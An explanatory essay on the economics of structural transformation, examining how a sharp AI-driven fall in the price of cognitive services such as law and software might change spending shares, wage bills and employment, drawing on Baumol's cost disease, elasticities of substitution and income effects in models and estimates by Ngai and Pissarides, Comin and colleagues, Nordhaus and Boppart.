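# How consumption and employment shift between sectors when AI makes cognitive services cheap

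## Basic ideas about spending, prices and jobs by sector

Cognitive services are services whose main input is mental work. They include law, software, accounting, translation, analysis, and parts of teaching and medicine. For most of history only trained people could supply them, and their price followed those people's pay. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing part of the work for far less. If the price of a legal opinion or a computer program falls to a tenth of what it was, do people end up spending more or less on such work, and do more or fewer people earn a living from it?

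The fall in price does not settle either question. Clients will almost certainly want more legal opinions at a tenth of the price, but they may want three times as many or thirty times as many, and lawyers would fare very differently depending on which. The same problem arises whenever one part of an economy becomes much more productive than the rest. Economists call the wider process structural transformation, the long-run movement of spending, output and workers between broad sectors as an economy grows.

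### Which services count, and how large they are

US statistics have no category for cognitive services, so the closest approximation is the sum of three sectors where most work is mental: professional, scientific and technical services (law firms, accountants, engineers, consultants and computer systems designers); finance and insurance; and information (software publishers, film, broadcasting and telecommunications).

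Economists usually measure a sector's size by its value added, which is the value of what it produces minus what it pays other firms for inputs. US professional services had value added of $2,494 billion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026). Finance and insurance had value added of $2,806 billion at an annual rate in the last quarter of 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Value Added by Industry* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026) puts the information sector at 5.6% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the same quarter. The job counts below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and exclude the self-employed.

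| Sector | Share of US GDP, 2025 | Jobs, 2025 | Share of all US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, scientific and technical services | about 8% | 10.8 million | 6.3% |
| Finance and insurance | about 9% | 6.7 million | 4.0% |
| Information | about 6% | 2.9 million | 1.7% |
| Together | about 23% | 20.4 million | 12.0% |

These totals are rough. They include vets and telephone engineers, whose work is partly manual, but leave out schools and universities, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 14.9 million jobs. They also leave out hospitals and the mental work done in other industries. About 5.4 million Americans worked in computer and mathematical occupations in 2024, according to the Bureau's *Employment by major occupational group*. Software publishers and computer systems designers together employ only about 3 million people in all occupations, so at least 2 million computer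 specialists work elsewhere, in banks, factories and government offices. Buyers pay for their work in the price of a loan or a car.

Counting occupations avoids that last problem. Business and financial, computer, engineering, scientific, legal, and arts and media occupations made up 14.9% of employment in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). Adding teachers and librarians (5.9%) and health practitioners (6.3%) brings the total to 27.1%. Only parts of teaching and medicine are mental work of the relevant kind, so a fair range is 15% to 27% of jobs. Including managers (7.2%) and office and administrative staff (11.4%) as well would raise the total to 45.7%.

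In August 2026, the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sorted 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. The groupings combine three measures of what AI could in theory assist with and two measures of what people were using it for. They only rank occupations against one another, and the bureau warns that high exposure does not mean that jobs will be lost. The theoretical measures are also based on what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier, so they lag well behind current systems.

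Households directly buy only a small part of professional work. In 2024 they spent $140.7 billion on legal services and $75.7 billion on accounting and other business services, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures* (2025). Together that was roughly 1.5% of household spending on services, and it was small compared with the $2,355 billion of value added in professional services that year. Businesses, governments and foreign customers account for most of the difference, so how demand responds to a lower price depends heavily on what firms do.

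### The movement of jobs and output since 1900

In 1900, about 40% of American workers worked on farms. Fewer than 2% do now. Agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting accounted for 0.9% of US jobs in 2025, not counting self-employed farmers.

Manufacturing absorbed many of the people who left farming, and its share of jobs rose until the middle of the twentieth century, then fell. *Employment by major industry division, 1990, 2000, and projected 2010* (2001) puts manufacturing at 19.1 million of 124.3 million jobs in 1990, or about 15%. The Monthly Labor Review's *Employment by major industry sector* (2007) puts the share at 12.8% in 1996 and 9.4% in 2006. By 2025 it was 7.4%, though the statistical categories changed somewhat along the way. The number of manufacturing jobs rose from 12.3 to 12.6 million between 2015 and 2025, but total employment grew faster, so the share still fell.

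Services now make up around four fifths of US value added, according to *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022). Official tables can seem to show less because their figure for private services, 73.1% of GDP in early 2026, excludes government. Government produced about another 11% in 2023, according to *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024).

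Other countries have gone through much the same sequence. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) covers 39 countries over the postwar period, including Ghana, Taiwan and the United States. Generally, agriculture shrinks, manufacturing grows and later shrinks, and services become the largest sector. Economists explain this partly by uneven productivity growth, as William Baumol argued in the 1960s, and partly by changes in what people buy as they get richer, which is the usual explanation for why farming shrank.

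In these earlier episodes, workers moved from farming and manufacturing into services. Cheap cognitive services would instead affect people who already work in services, such as lawyers and programmers. Goods now make up a fifth of the economy, so, as Duernecker and colleagues point out, little is left to move out of goods production, and shifts between kinds of services matter more.

### Terms for describing demand

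A sector's *spending share* is the fraction of total spending that goes to it, measured at current prices. If a household spends $5,000 a month and $500 of that is on food, its food share is 10%.

An *Engel curve* shows how a household's spending on one kind of good varies with its total spending, with prices held fixed. One could draw the curve for restaurant meals by comparing richer and poorer households in the same city in the same year. *Engel's law*, named after the nineteenth-century statistician Ernst Engel, is the pattern that the share of spending that goes to food falls as income rises. If a household's budget doubles from $100 to $200 a day and its food bill rises from $20 to $30, its food share falls from 20% to 15%.

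*Income elasticity* is the percentage rise in the quantity demanded when income rises by one percent. If incomes rise by 10% and people buy 15% more restaurant meals and 3% more bread, the elasticity is 1.5 for restaurant meals and 0.3 for bread. As incomes rise, a growing share of spending goes to luxuries such as restaurant meals, whose elasticity is above one, and a shrinking share goes to necessities such as bread, whose elasticity is below one. Using US household data, Comin and colleagues estimated that income elasticity is highest for services, followed by manufactures and then agricultural products.

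*Price elasticity* is the percentage rise in the quantity demanded when the price falls by 1%. If translators cut their rates by 1% and customers order 2% more pages, the elasticity is 2. Demand is elastic when the elasticity is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

*Productivity*, in its simplest form, is output per worker. A translator who goes from finishing ten pages a day to forty has become four times as productive. For an industry, productivity growth is roughly the gap between output growth and job growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that output in computer systems design will grow by 3.4% a year until 2035 and jobs by 1.2%, which implies that output per job will rise by about 2.2% a year.

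### Why people can consume more and spend a smaller share

Spending is price times quantity, so a lower price reduces spending while the extra purchases increase it. A household with a yearly budget of $60,000 that buys three hours of legal and tax advice at $200 an hour spends $600 on advice, or 1% of its budget. If the price falls to $20 an hour and the household buys twelve hours, it gets four times as much advice for $240, or 0.4% of its budget, and spends the other $360 on something else. The share would rise above 1% only if the household bought more than thirty hours.

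With a constant price elasticity *e*, cutting the price to one tenth multiplies the quantity bought by 10 to the power *e*, and spending by 10 to the power *e* − 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, people buy about three times as much and spend about a third as much. At exactly 1, they buy ten times as much and spend the same as before. At 1.5, they buy about 32 times as much and spend roughly three times as much. This rule leaves out changes in income, which can change a sector's share of spending even when prices stay the same, as in the food example.

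In the US information sector, output has grown faster than spending. By the end of 2025 the sector's real output was 88% above its 2017 level and its prices were about 7% lower, so the money value of its output had risen by about 74%. A sector's share of GDP also depends on how fast the rest of the economy grows, and information's share rose slightly over the last year of that period, from 5.5% to 5.6%. Farming's share has fallen even though the country produces far more food than it did in 1900, and agriculture, forestry and fishing now account for 1% of GDP.

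### From spending to jobs

Two pieces of arithmetic connect what people spend on a sector to the number of people who work in it:

wage bill = spending on the sector × labour share

employment = wage bill ÷ average wage

The *labour share* is the fraction of the sector's income that workers receive. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, and some goes to taxes. Strictly, spending here means value added, the money left in the sector after it pays outside suppliers.

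In a hypothetical sector, clients spend $100 billion a year on a service, workers receive 60% of that (the labour share), and the average worker earns $100,000. The wage bill is therefore $60 billion, and the sector employs 600,000 people. AI then makes the service cheap. Demand is elastic enough for spending to rise to $120 billion, but machines do more of the work and the labour share drops to 45%, so the wage bill falls to $54 billion. At the old wage, that pays for 540,000 workers, so the sector loses 60,000 jobs even though its sales have grown by a fifth. If the average wage falls to $90,000, employment returns to 600,000. For small changes, the percentage change in jobs is roughly the percentage change in spending plus the percentage change in the labour share minus the percentage change in the wage.

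The number of jobs in a sector also equals the quantity produced divided by output per worker. If each lawyer can produce ten times as many opinions, the number of lawyers grows only if clients want more than ten times as many. Calculating jobs from spending gives the same result. If the wage and labour share stay the same, a tenfold rise in productivity cuts the price to a tenth, so spending increases only if the quantity rises more than tenfold.

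The number of jobs that a given amount of spending supports varies widely by sector. In 2025, professional services had about $230,000 of value added per job, while the information sector had about $590,000, based on an average of quarterly figures from the St. Louis Fed. A billion dollars of value added went with about 4,300 jobs in professional services and 1,700 in information. These are averages, and an additional billion might support a different number of jobs. Still, if clients moved their spending from law firms to software companies, employment would probably change even though total spending on cognitive services stayed the same.

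The number of jobs that spending supports also depends on wages. The average American employee earned $69,770 in May 2025, and the average employee in a business or financial occupation earned $95,230, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). A billion dollars in wages pays about 14,300 people at the lower figure and 10,500 at the higher one. When spending shifts from cognitive services to work at average pay, it can therefore support more jobs, though the people who worked in cognitive services may not want them.

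This arithmetic holds whatever happens, so it cannot predict how spending, labour shares or wages will move. It does show that a prediction about jobs has to be based on predictions about those three things.

### Two opposed expectations

Some people expect demand for cognitive services to grow as they become cheaper. They think high prices have kept out most potential buyers, such as tenants who never consult a lawyer, small firms that do without their own software, and patients who wait months for a specialist's opinion. When the price falls, these people start buying, and existing customers find uses that were not worth paying for before. Spending on cognitive services would then stay level or grow, and employment could grow with it if enough of the money still went to workers.

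Demand may instead saturate. A family needs one will and an annual tax return, and a company has only so many contracts to review. Once buyers have what they want, a lower price mostly saves them money to spend elsewhere, and the sector can meet demand with fewer workers. Employment in several industries has already fallen for this reason after long periods of growth.

In its *Employment Projections* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI to support demand for some occupations, while productivity gains may dampen it for others. It projects 926,700 more jobs in professional, scientific and technical services by 2035, a rise of 8.6%, which it attributes to demand for AI systems, research and related consulting. It also projects 752,100 fewer jobs in office and administrative support.

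In these projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that productivity will grow much as it has in the past and that the economy will be at full employment in 2035. The bureau explains that if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, output would be higher but its job figures would not change. Jobs move between sectors when productivity rises faster in some industries than in others, and the bureau says it has no data on which to base estimates of those differences.

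## How a fall in price changes a sector's share of spending

In the 1960s, American cities had to spend more every year to run the same schools, hospitals and police forces, even when reforming mayors tried to cut waste. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, attributed the rising costs to productivity growth in other sectors. When factories become more productive, wages rise across the economy, and services that cannot make the same gains have to pay the higher wages too. The same reasoning applies if AI makes cognitive services far more productive but changes other work little.

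### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol sorted activities by the role of labour in them. People who buy an air conditioner do not care how many hours of work went into it, so its makers can keep reducing those hours. In teaching and live music, the hours are a large part of what people are buying. Five musicians playing a half-hour quintet do two and a half hours of work, and audiences would not want them to do it in less. Baumol treated the difference as one of degree, since recordings can partly replace concerts, but he expected it to last because he thought it came from the nature of the work.

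His model has two sectors. Output per hour of work is constant in the stagnant sector and grows at a steady rate *r* in the progressive sector. Labour is the only cost, and both sectors pay the same hourly wage because workers would otherwise leave the lower-paying one.

Suppose that productivity in the progressive sector and wages everywhere both grow by 2% a year. A factory then pays each worker 2% more and gets 2% more from each, so its cost per unit stays the same. A theatre pays 2% more for the same performance, so its costs rise by 2% a year and double in 35 years. After *t* years,

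stagnant unit cost ÷ progressive unit cost = starting ratio × e^(*rt*)

The wage appears in both costs and cancels out. Relative cost therefore rises at rate *r* even if wages lag behind productivity, as long as wages stay equal in the two sectors.

The effect on spending and jobs depends on how buyers respond to the change in relative prices. If they keep dividing their money between the two sectors in the same proportions, each sector keeps its share of the workers, but the stagnant sector's output falls relative to the progressive sector's. With a gap of 2 percentage points in annual productivity growth, the ratio falls by 63% in 50 years. If buyers want the two outputs in fixed proportions, workers have to keep moving into the stagnant sector. With the same productivity gap, a stagnant sector that started with half the workforce would employ 73% of it after 50 years and eventually almost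 everyone.

Baumol saw examples of both. Families kept paying higher college fees because attractive jobs increasingly required a degree, so higher education took a growing share of their income. But hand-made furniture and made-to-measure clothes had shrunk to a small luxury trade, and he expected amateurs to take over some of the work that professionals could no longer sell.

AI could move much cognitive work from the stagnant sector to the progressive sector. If lawyers became ten times as productive while barbers worked as before, and their relative pay did not change, the price of a legal opinion would fall to a tenth of its current level relative to a haircut. Workers would move from law to hairdressing if customers kept buying opinions and haircuts in the same proportions, but nobody would have to move if customers kept spending the same share of their money on each.

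### The share formula

Fixed proportions and fixed spending shares are two points on a scale, which economists call the elasticity of substitution and write as σ. It is the percentage by which buyers increase the quantity of one good relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. Fixed proportions correspond to a σ of 0, and fixed spending shares to a σ of 1. If σ is the same at all prices, the quantities *q* and prices *p* of two goods obey

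*q*₁/*q*₂ = *k* × (*p*₁/*p*₂)^(−σ)

where *k* is a constant that reflects buyers' tastes. Multiplying both sides by *p*₁/*p*₂ turns quantities into spending:

spending on good 1 ÷ spending on good 2 = *k* × (*p*₁/*p*₂)^(1−σ)

With any number of sectors, each one's share of spending is proportional to a fixed weight *w* times its price to the power 1 − σ:

*s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ^(1−σ) ÷ (sum of *w*ⱼ*p*ⱼ^(1−σ) over all sectors)

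When σ is below 1, the exponent is positive, so a sector whose relative price falls loses share. The goods are complements, like houses and the legal work of transferring them. Cheaper legal work persuades few people to move. When σ is 1, the exponent is zero and prices don't affect shares. When σ is above 1, the exponent is negative, so a sector whose relative price falls gains share. The goods are substitutes, like sales forecasts and warehouse stock. A shop can use cheaper forecasts to keep less stock.

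The elasticity of substitution differs slightly from the price elasticity of demand, which compares the quantity of one service with its own price. For a sector with share *s*,

price elasticity = σ + (1 − σ)*s*

A 1% fall in the price of a service that takes up a share *s* of the budget makes buyers better off by *s*%. If they use the gain to buy more of everything in equal proportion, they buy *s*% more of the service. They also switch to it because its price has fallen by (1 − *s*)% relative to the average of all prices. This switching raises the amount they buy by another σ(1 − *s*)%. Adding the two increases gives the formula above.

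The price elasticity almost equals σ for a sector with a tiny share of spending. For a sector with 30% of spending and a σ of 0.5, it is 0.65. The two measures are always on the same side of 1, so either is enough to tell whether a price cut will raise or lower a sector's share. But the price elasticity changes as the share changes, which matters when the price falls a lot.

### When workers move towards the slower sector

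Ngai and Pissarides (2007), in *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth*, built this kind of demand into a model with many sectors and with capital as well as labour. The sectors differ only in how fast their total factor productivity grows, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined. Prices follow productivity: if it grows by 3% a year in one sector and 1% in another, the slower sector's relative price rises by 2% a year. For any two sectors that make only consumer goods,

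growth of the slower sector's employment relative to the faster one's = (1 − σ) × gap in productivity growth

If productivity grows two percentage points a year faster in one sector than in another and σ is 0.5, employment grows one point a year faster in the sector with slower productivity growth. Output still grows one point a year faster in the other sector. If σ is 1, no workers move, and if it is above 1, they move towards the sector with faster productivity growth. Baumol's prediction that workers collect in stagnant services therefore requires σ to be below 1.

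The model also explains how a sector can first gain workers and then lose them. When σ is below 1, a sector gains workers as long as its productivity growth is below the spending-weighted average. Spending keeps shifting towards sectors with slow productivity growth, which lowers the average. A sector with intermediate growth can therefore start below the average and end up above it, at which point it begins to lose workers. Ngai and Pissarides suggest that manufacturing employment rose and fell this way, because manufacturing productivity grew more slowly than farming's and faster than that of services. Cognitive services could switch from gaining to losing workers more abruptly if AI raised their own productivity growth.

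Whether a fall in price raises or lowers a sector's share of spending depends heavily on how finely the economy is divided into sectors. Ngai and Pissarides give the example of typewriters and word processors, which are such close substitutes that workers move to the industry with faster progress. A category as broad as cognitive services may be a complement to food and housing even though the services within it are close substitutes for one another.

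These results describe consumer demand, but businesses buy most professional services. According to Ngai and Pissarides, 43% of US industries' output in 1990 went to final consumption, 48% to other firms as inputs and 9% to investment. Their model assumes that firms divide their spending on inputs in fixed shares (a σ of 1), so jobs in making those inputs do not shift. They need this assumption to keep overall growth steady, so it is not evidence about how a company would react to cheap legal or software work.

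### A 90% fall in the price of cognitive services

Suppose cognitive services take 30% of spending and everything else takes 70%. AI then cuts the price of cognitive services by 90%, while other prices and total spending in dollars stay the same. The ratio of spending on cognitive services to spending on everything else starts at 30/70, or about 0.43, and the formula multiplies it by 0.1^(1−σ). If σ is 0.5, that factor is about 0.32, so the ratio falls to about 0.14 and cognitive services' share of spending falls from 30% to 12%.

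| σ | New share of spending on cognitive services | Quantity of cognitive services | Quantity of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 12% | 4 times as much | 26% more |
| 1 | 30% | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | about 58% | 19 times as much | 39% less |

At a σ of 0.5, people spend most of the savings on other things. At a σ of 1.5, they cut their purchases of everything else by two fifths to pay for more cognitive services. That would be a large sacrifice if everything else includes food, housing and care, though rising productivity in those sectors could offset some of the loss. A σ of 1.5 may be realistic for a modest price cut, but it is harder to believe for a 90% fall.

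These percentages would also be shares of the total wage bill if labour's share of income were the same in every sector and did not change. But AI is likely to lower labour's share in cognitive services. If workers there at first receive 60% of the sector's income, their pay is 18% of all spending in the economy. If σ is 0.5 and labour's share halves to 30%, their pay falls to 3.6%, a fifth of what it was. At unchanged wages, four in five of their jobs would disappear.

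When the labour share halves, the wage bill can fall even if σ is above 1. At a σ of 1, the wage bill halves. At 1.5, spending on cognitive services nearly doubles, but the wage bill still falls by about 4%. σ would have to be about 1.54 for the wage bill to stay the same.

### Evidence from American industries

In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2008) tested Baumol's predictions on US industries from 1948 to 2001, comparing each industry's productivity growth with the growth of its prices, output, employment and pay. The evidence was strongest for the prediction about prices. Prices rose faster in industries with slower productivity growth, by nearly the full difference in productivity growth, so customers received most of the benefit of technical progress. Pay and profits grew at similar rates in industries with fast and slow productivity growth, which supports Baumol's assumption that wages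 move together across industries.

Nordhaus found that stagnant industries' real output grew more slowly than other industries', but their share of spending rose. The relative quantities people bought had fallen by less than their relative prices had risen, as one would expect if σ is between 0 and 1.

The results for jobs were less uniform. Outside manufacturing, hours and employment grew more slowly in industries with fast productivity growth, but this pattern did not hold within manufacturing. This may be because manufacturers compete with foreign producers, so one that cuts its prices can win customers from abroad. Nordhaus also found that the growing weight of stagnant industries had slowed productivity growth across the economy.

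Rising incomes can also increase the share of services, so a rising share does not by itself show that σ is low. Comin and colleagues attribute over 73% of the movement of workers that their model predicts to income effects. This weakens any estimate of σ based only on the growth of services.

Some studies estimate the two effects separately. *The Shift to Services* (Schettkat and Yocarini, 2003), a review of this research, reports price elasticities for services of about 0.5 in the United States, 0.15 in France (statistically indistinguishable from zero) and 0.08 in Germany, based on annual data from 1977 to 1992. These estimates suggest that people cut back only a little when services become more expensive. But they cover services as a whole, over a period when no price change came close to 90%, so they are a weak guide to how clients would respond if legal advice became almost free.

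### The rising price of health care, education and professional work

Until now, most cognitive services have belonged to what Baumol called the stagnant sector, where slow productivity growth makes prices rise relative to those of other goods and services. *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) tracks US prices from 1950 to 2016, adjusted for general inflation.

| Product | Real price in 2016 (1950 = 100) |
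|---|---|
| Higher education | 586 |
| Primary and secondary education | 534 |
| Health care | more than 300 |
| Legal, accounting and other professional services | more than 300 |
| Car repair | 175 |
| All services | 157 |
| All goods | 53 |
| New vehicles | about 50 |
| Home appliances | about 14 |

Cars became cheaper while car repairs became more expensive, which fits Baumol's distinction because factories are easier to automate than garages. If the price of professional services fell 90% from its 2016 level, it would be about a third of its 1950 level.

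Helland and Tabarrok consider other explanations for the rise in education and health costs. Better quality cannot explain a fivefold rise in spending per school pupil, because the mathematics scores of 17-year-olds have barely changed since 1978. Administration has stayed at about 16% of spending at public colleges since 1980. Malpractice payments are 0.12% of health spending. The American health system wastes a lot of money, but waste can make costs high without making them rise for decades.

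They attribute the increase mainly to the cost of skilled workers. Spending on instruction per teacher, most of it pay and benefits, rose 2.6-fold between 1950 and 2013 after adjusting for inflation, and schools also hired more teachers per pupil. Doctors' real incomes have tripled since 1960 and the number of doctors per person has more than doubled, so the country spends about six times as much per person on their work. Productivity grew six times as much in manufacturing as in health, education and government services between 1950 and 2010.

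That gap is close to the roughly sixfold rise in health care prices relative to goods. Education prices rose ten- or elevenfold relative to goods, so something else must have contributed. For colleges, part of the reason is that the figures measure tuition and fees, and students have been paying a larger share of the cost. At public institutions, students' share rose from about 50% to nearly 75% between 2000 and 2015.

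Doctors' pay also fits Baumol's model less neatly than the price figures suggest. In the model, wages in stagnant services keep up with wages elsewhere. But doctors' and nurses' real incomes tripled while average income rose by half, and barbers, whose work has changed little, saw almost no increase. Helland and Tabarrok point out that skilled labour has become more valuable throughout the economy. This cause is separate from slow productivity growth in medicine, and AI could weaken it by making some of those skills less scarce.

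Critics of the book say that it blames government too little. Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, accepts the facts but argues that public spending greatly amplified the Baumol effect. If governments had spent much less on health and education, demand for doctors and teachers would have grown more slowly, and so would their wages and the prices of their services. Kling, in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, proposes that much of the increase comes from governments subsidising demand while restricting supply. Kling also sees that this explanation is hard to square with health spending having risen at the same rate in most developed countries, whose policies one might expect to differ. But patients pay little out of pocket in most of those countries, so the policies may be more alike than they look.

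Another Econlib post notes that the price of plastic surgery rose by 32% while consumer prices overall rose by 47%. Patients usually pay for cosmetic operations themselves, so the comparison suggests that insurance and subsidies have pushed up other medical prices. It could also mean that surgeons have found quicker ways to do cosmetic work, which would be consistent with Baumol.

If slow productivity growth makes medicine expensive, AI that takes over much of a doctor's reasoning should bring prices down. If licensing rules and subsidies are responsible, the cost of providing a diagnosis could fall a lot without patients or insurers paying much less, and medicine's share of spending would change little.

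## How rising income changes what people buy

Food takes 52% of the average household's spending in India and 12% in the United States, according to the surveys that Comin and colleagues used. This fits Engel's law, the pattern that food's share of spending falls as income rises. *Household consumption patterns and the sectoral composition of growing economies* (Chai, 2018) reports income elasticities for 45 countries. The elasticity for food is below 1 in almost all of them, and is 0.37 in the United States.

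As incomes rise, cognitive services could shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, if they are necessities, or grow if they are luxuries. This matters even if the rest of the economy does not grow, because a large fall in the price of cognitive services itself makes people richer.

### A price cut as a rise in income

After the 90% price fall in the last section's example, buyers can get everything they bought before for 73% of the money, because the cognitive services that used to cost $30 out of every $100 now cost $3. They can do better still by changing what they buy. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, the cost of their old standard of living falls to

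(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1^0.5)² ≈ 0.63

of what it was. The same money therefore goes 1/0.63 times as far, which is a rise in purchasing power of about 58%.

Not everyone would gain that much. The calculation holds total income constant, but some lawyers and programmers would earn less. Most households would also receive the gain indirectly, since businesses buy most professional work. If a bank spends less on lawyers and software, for example, its customers gain only if it lowers its fees.

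The extra purchasing power changes how much people buy of the service that became cheaper. For a service with share *s* of spending and income elasticity η,

price elasticity = σ(1 − *s*) + η*s*

The simpler formula in the last section assumed that η is 1. If cognitive services make up 30% of spending and σ is 0.5, raising η from 1 to 1.2 raises the price elasticity from 0.65 to 0.71. The elasticity would exceed 1 only if η exceeded about 2.2, at which point people would spend 65 cents of every extra dollar on cognitive services. For a service that makes up 2% of spending, η hardly affects the price elasticity.

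Being a luxury does little to stop a service's share of spending from falling when its price falls. It matters more when incomes also keep growing for other reasons. How much more depends on whether income effects persist once a country is rich, and economists make different assumptions about that in their models.

### Models in which income effects fade

The traditional model of Engel's law assumes that everyone needs a minimum amount of food. People buy this minimum first, then divide the rest of their budget among all goods in fixed proportions. Economists call these Stone-Geary preferences. Suppose the minimum costs $10 a day and people spend a tenth of the rest on better food.

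| Daily budget | Spending on food | Food's share | Income elasticity of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $11 | 55% | 0.18 |
| $100 | $19 | 19% | 0.53 |
| $1,000 | $109 | 11% | 0.92 |

The minimum amount of food a household needs takes up most of a poor household's budget, but becomes a negligible part of the budget as income rises. The income elasticity of demand for food therefore approaches 1, and food's share of spending levels off.

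The usual version treats services the opposite way, with people behaving as if they already owned some and starting to buy more only when they can afford to. Mestieri objects in the lecture slides *Structural Transformation* that the poorest economies would then consume no services, when in fact they do.

The model has a larger problem at high incomes. When Comin and colleagues fitted Stone-Geary preferences to 39 countries, the minimum for agriculture was worth up to 37% of total spending. In the United States, neither that minimum nor the services term was ever worth more than 0.1%. The model therefore implies that rising income stopped changing the broad composition of American spending long ago, and that only prices can explain why services kept growing.

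In the United States, the effect of income on what households buy has not faded as they became richer. Boppart (2013), in *Structural change and the Kaldor facts in a growth model*, sorted 164,628 households in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey into five income groups. Richer groups spent a smaller share on goods and a larger share on services. Over about 25 years, the goods share fell at a similar rate in every group, so the proportional gaps in that share between rich and poor stayed roughly the same. If the effect of income faded, those gaps should have narrowed as everyone became richer.

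### A model in which income effects last

Comin and colleagues give each sector its own income parameter, ε, alongside a single σ for all sectors. They define a household's real consumption *C*, a measure of how well off it is, through the equation

sum over all sectors of *w*ᵢ^(1/σ) × (*q*ᵢ ÷ *C*^(εᵢ))^((σ−1)/σ) = 1

where *q*ᵢ is the quantity of good *i* and *w*ᵢ is a fixed weight for tastes. To reach a higher *C*, a household needs more of everything, but when σ is below 1 the amount it needs grows fastest for goods with a high ε. If every ε is the same, this is the ordinary demand system of the last section, in which income has no effect on shares. Economists call the general case nonhomothetic constant-elasticity-of-substitution preferences. "Nonhomothetic" means that spending shares change as people get richer, even at fixed prices.

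A household that reaches a given *C* as cheaply as possible, with total spending *E*, devotes to good *i* the share

*s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (*p*ᵢ*C*^(εᵢ) ÷ *E*)^(1−σ)

Dividing one sector's share by another's removes *E*, and taking logarithms gives the demand equation:

log(*s*ᵢ/*s*ⱼ) = constant + (1 − σ) log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) + (1 − σ)(εᵢ − εⱼ) log *C*

The price term is the same as in the share formula, and the last term is the income effect. Suppose prices are constant, σ is 0.5, the gap between two sectors' income parameters is 0.4, and real consumption grows by 2% a year. Spending on one sector then grows 0.4% a year faster than spending on the other. Because the gap is fixed, this difference in growth rates continues however rich people become.

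*C* can't be observed directly, but the model can be used to calculate it from a household's total spending and the price and spending share of any one sector. That leaves only σ and the ratios between the income parameters to estimate, so the researchers set manufacturing's ε to 1.

A sector's income elasticity also depends on what else people buy:

ηᵢ = σ + (1 − σ) × εᵢ ÷ (spending-weighted average of ε)

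As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their budget on sectors with a high ε. This raises the average ε and lowers every sector's income elasticity, so a luxury can become a necessity. In the cross-country estimates for 2000, manufactured goods had an elasticity of 1.15 in Tanzania and 0.95 in the Netherlands, while services had elasticities of 1.29 and 1.04. Once services make up most of the budget, individual services can still be strong luxuries, but services as a group cannot, because the average elasticity across all spending has to equal 1.

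### Estimates from households and countries

For the United States, Comin and colleagues used 60,925 observations from the Consumer Expenditure Survey from 1999 to 2010, covering urban households whose head was aged 25 to 64. They counted food eaten at home as agriculture, and vehicles, furniture, clothing and similar products as manufacturing. Services included housing, utilities, health, restaurant meals and entertainment.

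A household with a big bill in one quarter looks richer than it is if judged by its spending that quarter, so the study used annual income to predict each household's normal level of spending. It also replaced local prices with average prices from other regions, because a local surge in demand could raise local prices.

In the first specification, σ was 0.26, and the income parameter was 0.80 lower for agriculture and 0.65 higher for services than for manufacturing. For the average household, this gives income elasticities of 0.37 for agriculture, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. Adding controls for region and date changed the gaps from manufacturing to −0.95 for agriculture and +0.82 for services. Splitting the sample at the median income gave a services gap of 0.75 in the poorer half and 0.59 in the richer half, a difference that could be due to chance.

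The Indian survey, from 2007 to 2012, lacks reliable price data. The researchers instead compared households in the same district, month and income group, assuming they faced the same prices. This method can estimate only the ratio of the services gap to the agriculture gap. The ratio was −0.78 in India and −0.80 in the United States, which is very close given how much the two countries' incomes differ.

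The third data set covers 39 countries, with an average of 42 years for each, and uses shares of employment instead of spending. The agriculture gap was −0.98, similar to the household figure, but the services gap was only 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.60). The estimate of σ was 0.57.

If real consumption triples and prices stay the same, the household estimates imply that spending on services rises by about 70% relative to spending on manufactured goods. The cross-country estimates imply a rise of about 8%. Both support the view that services are more of a luxury than manufactured goods, but they differ widely on how much more.

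### How much of past change came from income

Price changes alone cannot explain the move to services in the United States. Boppart shows that since the Second World War, goods' share of consumer spending has fallen by about 1% a year while their price relative to services has fallen by 1.6% a year. Over the same period people bought more services relative to goods, even though services were becoming relatively more expensive. With a constant σ and no income effect, the relative quantity should have moved the other way, or stayed still if σ were 0. (Nordhaus found that output in stagnant industries did lag behind, but many services are not stagnant.)

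To measure the two effects, Comin and colleagues used their cross-country estimates to calculate how much relative employment would have varied within each country if only prices, or only real consumption, had changed. The results are percentages of the variation that the model predicts.

| Employment | Price effects alone | Income effects alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture relative to manufacturing | 2% | 98% |
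| Services relative to manufacturing | 27% | 84% |

The figures for services add up to more than 100% because the two effects partly offset each other. The 73% attributed to income in the last section counts only what price effects alone don't explain.

That is 73% of the reallocation the model predicts, which is much less than the reallocation that occurred. The model reproduces 29% of the variation in employment shares around each country's average, about twice as much as Stone-Geary preferences do. A 2019 version by Comin and colleagues puts the contribution at "over 75%". Its abstract describes this as a share of the observed patterns of structural change, but its introduction accurately describes it as a share of the reallocation the model predicts.

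Prices also mattered more in rich countries. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, price effects alone accounted for 36% of the predicted shift between manufacturing and services.

Boppart found that price and income effects were about equally important in the United States. That model has only two sectors, and goods' share of a household's spending is

constant × (spending ÷ price of services)^(−*a*) × (price of goods ÷ price of services)^*b*

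where *a* measures the income effect and *b* the response to prices. Spending per person, measured against the price of services, grew by 1.6% a year. Since the relative price of goods fell at the same rate and goods' share fell by 1% a year, *a* and *b* must add up to about 0.625.

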